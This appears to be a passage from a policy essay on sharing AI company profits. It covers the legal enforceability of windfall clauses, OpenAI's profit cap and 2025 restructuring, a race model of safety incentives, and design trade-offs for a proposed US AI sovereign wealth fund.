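Because the windfall clause is a contract, the distributor could sue if the firm didn't pay. American courts often enforce promises to charities even when the charity gives nothing in return. Some states, including California and New York, also require the charity to have acted on the promise, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would count. Small early payments would also make it harder for the firm to argue that it never meant to be bound.

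Shareholders might sue to stop the payments, arguing that they breach the directors' duty to act in the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a suit to fail in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because courts there judge a decision by what directors could reasonably expect when they made it. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, but that didn't make it unreasonable to grant them in 2005. Shareholders would also normally have only three years after the pledge was signed to sue.

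A company could instead write the pledge into its charter, the document that sets out its purpose and its shareholders' rights. O'Keefe and colleagues barely discuss this option. Directors and a majority of shareholders can normally amend a charter, and they would gain from dropping the pledge. The charter can make amendments harder by giving one class of shares a veto.

A third option is to rely on directors' duties. Some companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But Delaware law gives directors a lot of discretion in doing this, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the duty. Directors could therefore share much less money than the public expected without changing any document.

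| Route | Who could sue to enforce it | Who has to agree to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The distributor | The firm and the distributor |
| Charter | Mainly shareholders | Directors and shareholders, and any class of shares with a veto |
| Directors' duties in a public benefit corporation | Shareholders with a minimum stake | Often nobody, because directors have discretion |

The contract is the strongest of these, but only if the distributor is independent of the firm, because otherwise the two could agree to weaken the terms. The distributor could also misuse the money. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for that, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside group a contractual right to monitor and sue them.

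Some forms of evasion are fairly easy to prevent. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so the firm couldn't hide profits in one. If the firm sold its AI systems to a company that hadn't signed, the proceeds would count as profit. It's much harder to plan for a firm that has become one of the world's most powerful organisations and can bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor a stake in the firm and access to any AI that would help the firm in court. These measures might help in an ordinary dispute but wouldn't do much if courts could no longer enforce their rulings.

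### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. Four years later it needed billions of dollars for computing, so it created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said that its first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that the nonprofit would own any returns above the caps. TechCrunch pointed out that an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected later investors to get lower caps.

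OpenAI negotiated each cap separately with the investor, so the public had no contract to enforce. OpenAI also warned in its announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

OpenAI reportedly loosened its profit cap within a few years of pledging it. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post citing 2023 articles in The Economist and The Information, the cap was to rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. The post adds that OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change. If the report is right, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times after ten years.

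In 2024 OpenAI proposed a much bigger change, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control after she and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, pressed the company.

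OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. All own ordinary shares with no cap. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls the extra shares "significant" but doesn't specify how many.

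The attorneys general secured detailed promises about control. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Separately, a special class of shares, Class N, lets the foundation appoint and remove the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation can therefore keep control of the board even if it sells its whole 26 per cent stake.

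The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI would be quite hard to cancel, because both parties would have to consent in writing. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute. But the foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or a significant cut in its special rights. That gives the attorney general time to go to court but no automatic veto.

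The agreement protects the money much less than it protects control. It doesn't protect the principal, because it doesn't require the foundation to keep its ordinary shares, and it has no rule on how much the foundation must spend.

The foundation is also not very independent of the company. When the deal closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, sat on the company's board, though the agreement required one of the seven to leave the company's board within a year. The foundation's board approved the new terms unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

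### Did the nonprofit lose by the change?

Critics can argue that the foundation gave up most of its claim on extreme profits, which were the reason for the cap. OpenAI answers that the foundation now has a valuable stake that it doesn't have to wait for. In *Built to benefit everyone*, the company's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", meaning before AI reaches roughly human-level general ability.

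A simple example shows when each arrangement gives the nonprofit more. Suppose investors put in $10 billion and could receive up to 100 times that, or $1 trillion. Under the old arrangement, assume that the nonprofit gets nothing until they have received the full $1 trillion, and then gets everything else. Under the new one, it gets 26 per cent of the company's value from the start. Ignore the warrant, taxes and any new shares that would shrink the 26 per cent. If the company is worth *V* trillion dollars, the two arrangements give the same amount when:

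*V − 1 = 0.26V*, so *V ≈ 1.35*

The new stake is therefore worth more than the old claim only until the company's value passes $1.35 trillion. The table also shows the old claim in 2040 if the caps had risen by 20 per cent a year from 2025, as the press reported. The investors' limit would by then be $15.4 trillion.

| Company value ($ trillion) | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, rising caps (2040) | 26 per cent stake |
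|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 20.8 | 19.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 30 | 29 | 14.6 | 7.8 |

With fixed caps, the nonprofit gave up a great deal in the scenarios that a windfall pledge is meant for. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get less than a third of what its old claim would have paid. The warrant might recover some of this, but the nonprofit would need 80 per cent of the company to match the old claim at that value. With rising caps, the old claim would have paid more only if the company were worth more than $20 trillion in 2040. So the reported change to the caps, which OpenAI never announced, may have cost the nonprofit more than the restructuring did.

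The real caps and the amounts behind them aren't public, so nobody outside the company can calculate the break-even point. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyse the deal, but her statement gives no figure for the value of the old claim.

The new stake has given the foundation more resources for now. It began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the stake for only two months.

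OpenAI has since taken a first step towards selling shares to the public, as Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell its shares. It would also make the old cap much harder to restore, because the new shareholders would have paid for uncapped shares.

### When would companies want to sign?

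O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted the money to be shared. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) ask whether a pledge could also make AI companies compete more safely. They add a pledge to the model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016.

In the model, several firms race to build an extremely powerful AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows firms down, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing. "Enmity" measures how bad it is for a firm to lose to a rival, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

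If firms know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses:

*safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. The leader could choose a higher level, but then its rival might overtake it.

Now suppose every firm has promised to give away about 65 per cent of the prize, and values donated money at 80 per cent of money it wins. Losing is now less bad, because most of the prize goes to causes that the loser also values. Effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the leader can choose full safety. Although the leader gives up some of the prize, its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87 because it no longer risks losing everything. The loser's rises from 0.2 to about 0.70.

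Firms gain by joining the pledge if they value the donations enough and the race is dangerous enough. More competitors, closer capabilities and greater enmity make the pledge more attractive because there is more danger to remove.

A firm would prefer to withdraw from the pledge if its lead is so large that it would choose full safety anyway, because the pledge then costs it money and gives it nothing. A firm with a smaller lead might want to keep the pledge but give away less. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely wish to withdraw, but their model seems to support this only for close races. In their standard example, two firms have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. About 56 per cent of the time, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead and so would choose full safety without the pledge.

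If such a leader withdrew, the race would be no more dangerous, but the public would lose the money. The model therefore supports a pledge more strongly as a safety measure than as a way to fund a dividend.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that there is only one winner and that the pledge takes effect only if every firm signs, so a single refusal would cancel it. It also assumes that disaster hurts all the firms equally. If disaster hurt mainly other people, firms would have less reason to pay for safety. Finally, the model assumes that the winner pays what it promised, so it can't show that a court could force the winner to pay.

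### Would a windfall account reward chief executives?

Bova and colleagues also assume that the winner and the losers would feel the same way about the donations. A forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that they wouldn't, because in practice the winning firm's chief executive would decide where the money went.

Suppose a chief executive owns 10 per cent of a firm and, without a pledge, would get 10 per cent of its profits. If the firm gives away half its profits, their own share falls to 5 per cent, but they may be able to direct the donated half to causes they choose. They can't spend that money on themselves, but they could fund political projects, which many very rich people care about more. A rival who disagrees with their politics would then have even more reason to try to beat them.

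This would undo the safety benefit in the model. If the winner values the donations as much as profit, and the losers dislike the donations as much as they dislike the winner keeping the money, the pledge changes no one's payoff. If the losers dislike the donations more, the pledge makes the race more dangerous.

One commenter replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying the money to a trust that the firm doesn't control. In one sketch, every living person would be an equal beneficiary and could hold the trustees to account. The post's author answered that they knew of no firm that had set up a legally binding trust like this, and that management would have a lot of influence over its design. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving firms some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign.

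The reply holds for an independent trust, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't one while Altman and most of its other directors also sit on the company's board. The post suggests naming the beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. A chief executive would then have no fund to direct, and the pledge would be harder to change quietly because people would know what they stood to lose.

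## How would an AI fund withstand the pressures that changed earlier funds?

Under Senator Sanders's bill, a later Congress could stop paying people from the AI fund without selling any of its shares or repealing any part of the law. For example, it could use the whole yearly payout to replace money it already spends on health care. The payments would also halve if AI shares lost half their value. Better rules could delay a cut or make it more visible, but most would create other problems.

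### The payment before and after a crash

Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 a person. Suppose AI shares then fall by half at the start of a fiscal year and don't recover. Because the bill's average covers only one year, the payment immediately falls to about $515. With a five-year average, the payment would take five years to fall that far.

| Payment per person ($) | One-year average, all paid in cash | One-year average, half to services | Five-year average, all paid in cash | Five-year average, half to services |
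|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,029 | 515 | 1,029 | 515 |
| First year after | 515 | 257 | 926 | 463 |
| Second year | 515 | 257 | 824 | 412 |
| Third year | 515 | 257 | 721 | 360 |
| Fourth year | 515 | 257 | 618 | 309 |
| Fifth year | 515 | 257 | 515 | 257 |

These figures leave out running costs and assume that the payouts themselves don't shrink the fund.

A fall of half would be severe but plausible. *Stress testing*, a report by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's fund, includes an "AI correction" in which the fund's shares lose 53 per cent of their value. Its bonds gain 10 per cent, so the whole fund loses 35 per cent. The managers deliberately choose severe and unlikely scenarios. But their fund owns shares in thousands of companies, and one that owned only AI companies would probably do worse. DW reports that AI shares fell sharply in June and July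 2026 before many of them rebounded.

Averaging would protect recipients partly by drawing down the fund. In the first year after the fall, the fund would pay out $315 billion, or 9 per cent of the $3.5 trillion it had left. Over five years, it would pay $350 billion more than under the bill's rule. Norway could sell bonds to get through such a period, but the AI fund would have to sell shares at half their former price. Averaging would also help less if the crash came early. With only two yearly values to average in the fund's second year, the payment would drop straight to about $770.

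A five-year average cannot smooth out a slump that lasts ten years. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, has called a lost decade "the ultimate test of the fund model", according to Chief Investment Officer's *Norges Bank CEO Warns Disasters, Crises Could Wipe Out $2.4T SWF*. He points out that tax revenue could fall and unemployment costs rise while the fund's payouts shrank. Congress would then have good reasons to want to spend the AI fund's money on something other than cheques.

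### Cash or votes

The fund would struggle to pay $1,030 a person even without a crash. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that a 5 per cent payout is about ten times what technology companies typically pay in dividends. If the AI companies paid 0.5 per cent, the fund would receive $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person. To raise the rest, it would have to sell shares and so lose votes. Cameron concludes that the government can use its stake to control the companies or to pay people, but can't keep doing both.

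Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who first proposed this kind of tax, disagree. They say in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the stake is so large that the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence. That is true for a while. If the fund sold 4.5 per cent of its shares every year, it would own about 32 per cent of each company after ten years, which would still make it very powerful, and 20 per cent after twenty. But its stake would fall below half in the first year, and it could then no longer block a shareholder resolution by itself.

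So Cameron is right that there is a trade-off, but it would take decades to play out. The bill leaves the choice open.

### How Congress could redirect the payout

Congress would have its best opportunity to redirect the money when it voted on the payout each year. The U.S. Senate bill lets Congress decide both how much to pay out, up to 5 per cent, and how to use the money. The Senate summary of the bill, however, says the fund "will distribute" 5 per cent, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz describe the fund as obliged to make distributions.

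Suppose Congress voted to spend the whole $350 billion on Medicare. The general fund paid about $550 billion towards Medicare in fiscal 2025, so Congress could cut that contribution to $200 billion and use the savings for defence or tax cuts. Medicare's budget would stay the same and nobody would get a cheque. Yet the money would have gone to health care, one of the bill's stated purposes, and the fund would still own all its shares. This would be substitution on a much larger scale than in the lottery cases.

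Congress could also appropriate less than 5 per cent, which would leave more money in the fund. Under the tax code's general rule for trust funds of this type, spare cash goes into Treasury securities. The bill puts an independent commission in charge of the fund's assets but does not specify whether that rule would apply. If it did, the companies' dividends could pay for other government business, as Social Security's surpluses did.

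A rule that protects only the principal wouldn't stop either of these, because neither would draw on the principal. Alaska's constitution protects the principal, but the courts still let politicians pay less than the dividend formula required.

### How AI differs from oil

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents, but both invested income from one industry in a wide range of assets. The AI fund would start with shares in one industry and might keep them.

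Owning many AI companies wouldn't spread the risk much. In a letter to Norway's finance ministry, Norges Bank (2026) explains that many of the world's largest companies now depend on the same few things, including the return on AI infrastructure, American technology regulation and the supply of advanced chips. In its 2024 scenario, the bank estimated that Norway's fund would lose 18 per cent if AI disappointed investors. Its 2025 estimate was 35 per cent, though it also made that scenario harsher. The bank still advises against limiting the share of any company or sector, because the fund might miss the best investments and because AI affects companies in every sector. That advice is reasonable for a broadly diversified fund but of little help to one that owns half of a single industry.

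The AI fund could reduce its risk by gradually selling some of its shares and buying other assets. If it held 30 per cent of its money in bonds and AI shares halved, the payment would fall to about $670 instead of $515. But it would have to cut its stake in each company from 50 per cent to 35 to do this. The bill also has no rule like Norway's, which makes its fund buy shares after a large fall and sell them after a rise, so that doing so in a crisis doesn't depend on the managers' courage.

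AI profits can also move or disappear more easily than oil. An oilfield stays where it is, and the government can tax whoever pumps the oil. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, points out that an AI company's value depends on continued innovation in competitive global markets, and warns that taking half the stock could discourage that innovation. The bill is meant to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their legal headquarters abroad, but it can't prevent a foreign competitor from selling a similar product for less.

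However, the bill deals well with changes in which companies lead the AI industry, because its tax would also apply to new AI companies once they grew large enough. If a start-up displaced OpenAI, the public would own half of the start-up too. A fund built from one-off donations by today's leading companies would lose its money in that case.

### Would the government regulate companies it half owned?

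If a safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion, and the annual payment would fall by about $100 per person, or $400 for a family of four. Voters would notice the smaller cheque, but they might never know about an accident the rule had prevented.

Critics on both the left and the right worry about whether an AI fund would withstand these pressures. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, fear that regulators would hesitate to enforce rules against companies the government owned, and that officials would buy from those companies instead of from newer rivals. They also worry that a president would put political pressure on the companies and call it protecting the public's investment.

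The journalist Hamilton Nolan supports strict regulation of AI but objects to the fund because of how it would affect voters. In *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*, he argues that it would teach hundreds of millions of people to think like investors in AI. They would then have a reason to overlook lost jobs or unsafe products as long as profits kept rising. Hammond wanted this kind of loyalty for Alaska's fund, but an AI fund might also make people loyal to AI companies.

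Governments have both owned and regulated companies before. The newsletter writer scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, says this mostly worked with banks, carmakers and oilfields because a healthy company served the government as both owner and regulator. Most of the stakes the US government took in banks after the 2008 crisis were also temporary and non-voting. But with AI, the most profitable product might be the one a regulator most wants to delay.

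Oil fits this account less well once climate change is considered. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026; Nathan Sanders, not the senator) argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They would rather tax AI companies and build public AI models that compete with private ones, as Swiss researchers have begun to do. But most of Norway's oil income comes from taxes and the state's own share of the fields, not from shares held by its wealth fund. A government that relied on a large AI tax would also have a reason to protect AI profits, so their alternative would reduce the conflict of interest only if it raised less money or came with fewer dividend cheques.

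Defenders of public ownership can make a similar reply to Nolan. Seven big technology companies account for roughly a third of the value of the main American share index, according to the British magazine Prospect. Anyone whose pension follows that index already gains when AI companies do well. The fund would give a similar stake to people without pensions or savings, who now bear the risks of AI without owning any of it.

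In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, an article for The Nation, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) also think critics ignore what the public could gain. They point out that European and Asian governments commonly own parts of large companies, and that the US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is now worth five times what it paid. Their main question is whether the public gets any say in how a few companies change work and public debate. A regulator can forbid a product, but a director appointed to represent the public can hear about it while the company is still planning it.

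Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the bill with the private deals they expect the president and AI companies to make without it. Such deals would probably give the public no votes, and this president or the next could cancel them without asking anyone. An article in Tech Policy Press makes the related point that companies might regard donating small stakes as a cheap way to avoid tougher treatment later.

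The two sides also disagree about whether the tax is legal. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that taking half a company's stock without paying for it would violate the Constitution. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That case supports collecting a tax in something other than cash, but it doesn't settle whether taking half a company's stock counts as a tax.

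The bill's ethics rules for commissioners would reduce the conflict of interest but couldn't remove it, because Congress writes the laws on AI and its members would face voters after the payment fell. Universal Asset Owners lists other partial remedies, such as limits on ministers' power to direct a fund and exit rules agreed in advance, but notes that a political trade-off would remain.

A more thorough remedy would be to give up control. The economist Dean Baker, who opposes the bill and thinks AI is probably a bubble, suggests in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that all companies should instead pay their corporate tax in non-voting shares. If AI shares made up a third of such a fund and lost half their value while the rest held steady, a payment of $1,030 would fall to about $860, though in practice other shares would probably fall too. The government would have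 much less reason to favour AI companies, but the public would have no votes in them.

Similar arguments shaped Social Security. According to the Hoover essay, people in the 1930s debated whether its reserves should eventually be invested in company shares. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, business groups and many New Deal supporters feared that this would give Washington too much power over the economy. Congress kept the reserves in government debt instead, which avoided government ownership of companies but gave the Treasury an easy source of cash.

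### Should the purpose be fixed before the money arrives?

The US government already earns income from the company shares it has acquired, but Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, notes that this income has no defined use. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares towards Trump Accounts.

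Sanders's own reasons for the fund don't point to a single purpose either. Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists three: to compensate people for the writing and other work that AI companies trained on, to give the government a say in the companies, and to share the profits. Compensation would arguably be due to writers and artists all over the world. The bill declares that AI is built on humanity's knowledge and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but it reserves the payments for Americans.

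The case for choosing a purpose now is that somebody could later hold Congress to it. Nobody can show that the government has failed to use a particular $350 billion to provide "a decent and dignified standard of living". But if the law said that half of every payout must go in equal payments to all residents, each person could work out what they were owed, and a court could check whether they had received it. Congress would also find it harder to use the money to replace existing spending, because it doesn't currently send everyone a cheque that it could cut. It could still reduce food aid or housing support on the grounds that people now had a dividend, unless the law forbade that.

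Even with a clear purpose, an AI fund would need a way to pay people without an annual vote. The dividend could go out automatically, as Superfund's tax money now does. Payments would then continue unless Congress passed a law to stop them, which the president could veto.

The case for waiting is that nobody knows how much money there will be or who will need it. A fund of $1 trillion would pay each person about $150 a year, and a fund of $30 trillion would pay about $4,400. The smaller fund might do more good if all its money went to people in serious need, while the larger one could change how most people live.

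Job losses are just as uncertain. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, Prospect reports, so $350 billion could replace only about 3 per cent of their pay. If AI put 20 million people out of work, dividing that $350 billion equally among all Americans would give each of them $1,030, while reserving it for those 20 million would give each $17,500. If those job losses never came, as Baker expects, nobody would qualify for payments from a fund for displaced workers.

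Later voters may also have better reasons than today's drafters. Ireland broke a promise when it used its pension reserve to rescue banks, but it faced an emergency that the drafters of its rules hadn't foreseen in 2000.

These are good reasons not to fix every detail, but they don't justify a purpose as broad as the one in the bill. Congress could decide now who should benefit and what share they should get, and the dollar amounts would rise and fall with the fund. It has much less reason to choose now between, say, hospitals and retraining. But if Congress leaves everything open, the choice will fall to whichever party controls the budget each year, not to wiser future voters, and that party will usually have something urgent to pay for.

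### Changing a purpose that has failed

In charity law, the doctrine of cy-près ("as near as possible") lets a court redirect a charitable gift if its original purpose has become impossible or impractical. The new purpose must be close to what the donor intended.

The abolitionist Francis Jackson left money for the campaign against slavery. Slavery had ended by the time of *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), so a Massachusetts court directed the money to schools for formerly enslaved people in the South.

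Courts don't redirect a gift just because the money could do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil company shares to help people in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco. Shell then bought the company, and the gift grew from roughly $10 million to more than $250 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby, but in 1986 a court refused, because there were still ways to spend it in Marin. An AI fund could easily face the same problem if it grew far beyond what its founders expected.

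Cy-près could apply to a charity that received money under a windfall clause. It wouldn't apply to a federal trust fund, whose purpose Congress can change at any time, but Congress could write a similar rule into the law. For example, the fund might help workers displaced by AI, and if fewer than a million people qualified for five years in a row, the money would go to a second purpose named in advance, such as topping up low wages. An independent body would confirm that the condition had been met, so Congress couldn't declare the first purpose a failure in a year when it needed money.

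A rule like this would have stopped Ireland from using its pension fund to rescue banks, because paying pensions was still possible in 2009. Some people would see that as its main advantage. But a government in a real emergency would probably repeal the rule, so it may be better to include a narrow emergency clause that caps how much the government can borrow from the fund and requires repayment. The other danger is that officials, with a court's approval, interpret "near" more and more generously until the fund drifts from its original purpose.

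### Designs between fixed and open

| Design | Failure it prevents | Failure it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Save first, choose the uses later | Payments that exceed income, as in Mongolia | A raid on a large balance that nobody is receiving money from yet, as in Ireland |
| A guaranteed dividend share | Gradual cuts to the cheque, as in Alaska | Voters who oppose saving or safety rules that would reduce the next cheque |
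| Scheduled reviews | A purpose that no longer fits | A lapse when Congress can't agree, as with the Superfund taxes |
| A minimum balance | Slow exhaustion of the principal | A sudden stop to payments after a crash |
| A supermajority to change the rules | A quick raid by a narrow majority | Deadlock over changes that most people want, as in Alaska |

If the AI fund paid nothing for ten years and grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, it would reach about $11.4 trillion, enough to pay each person about $1,680 a year instead of $1,030. But people who lost their jobs in the first decade would get nothing. Legislators also might not wait that long. According to the Hoover essay, the 1935 Social Security Act was meant to build up a large reserve, but within four years Congress had largely switched to paying benefits out of current taxes.

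A guaranteed dividend of half the payout would give each person about $515 at first. It would protect only that half, so Congress could still use the other $175 billion to replace existing spending on services. Recipients would probably watch the dividend much more closely than the other half.

Scheduled reviews are safest if the fund's existing purpose continues unless Congress votes to change it. If the purpose expired at each review, its opponents would only have to block renewal, as opponents of the Superfund taxes did in 1995.

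A minimum balance set in dollars could do a lot of harm in a fund this volatile. With a floor of $4 trillion, a fall by half would take the fund to $3.5 trillion and stop the payments completely. New Mexico's floor is much gentler because it ends only the extra part of the payout. The AI fund could instead have a floor measured in shares, such as a rule that it must always keep a quarter of each company, which a crash wouldn't trigger. If the fund sold 4.5 per cent of its shares a year, it would reach that floor after about 15 years, giving Congress time to plan for smaller payments.

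Whether these rules last depends on how easily Congress can change them. Congress could pass a law requiring a two-thirds vote to alter the fund, but a later Congress could repeal that law by an ordinary majority. Canada's national pension fund has stronger protection, because changing the law that governs it requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces, according to the Hoover essay. The closest American equivalent is a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states. An AI fund is unlikely to get one soon. Without one, the part of the fund most likely to last is probably an equal, automatic dividend, because Congress would have to vote openly to take it away.
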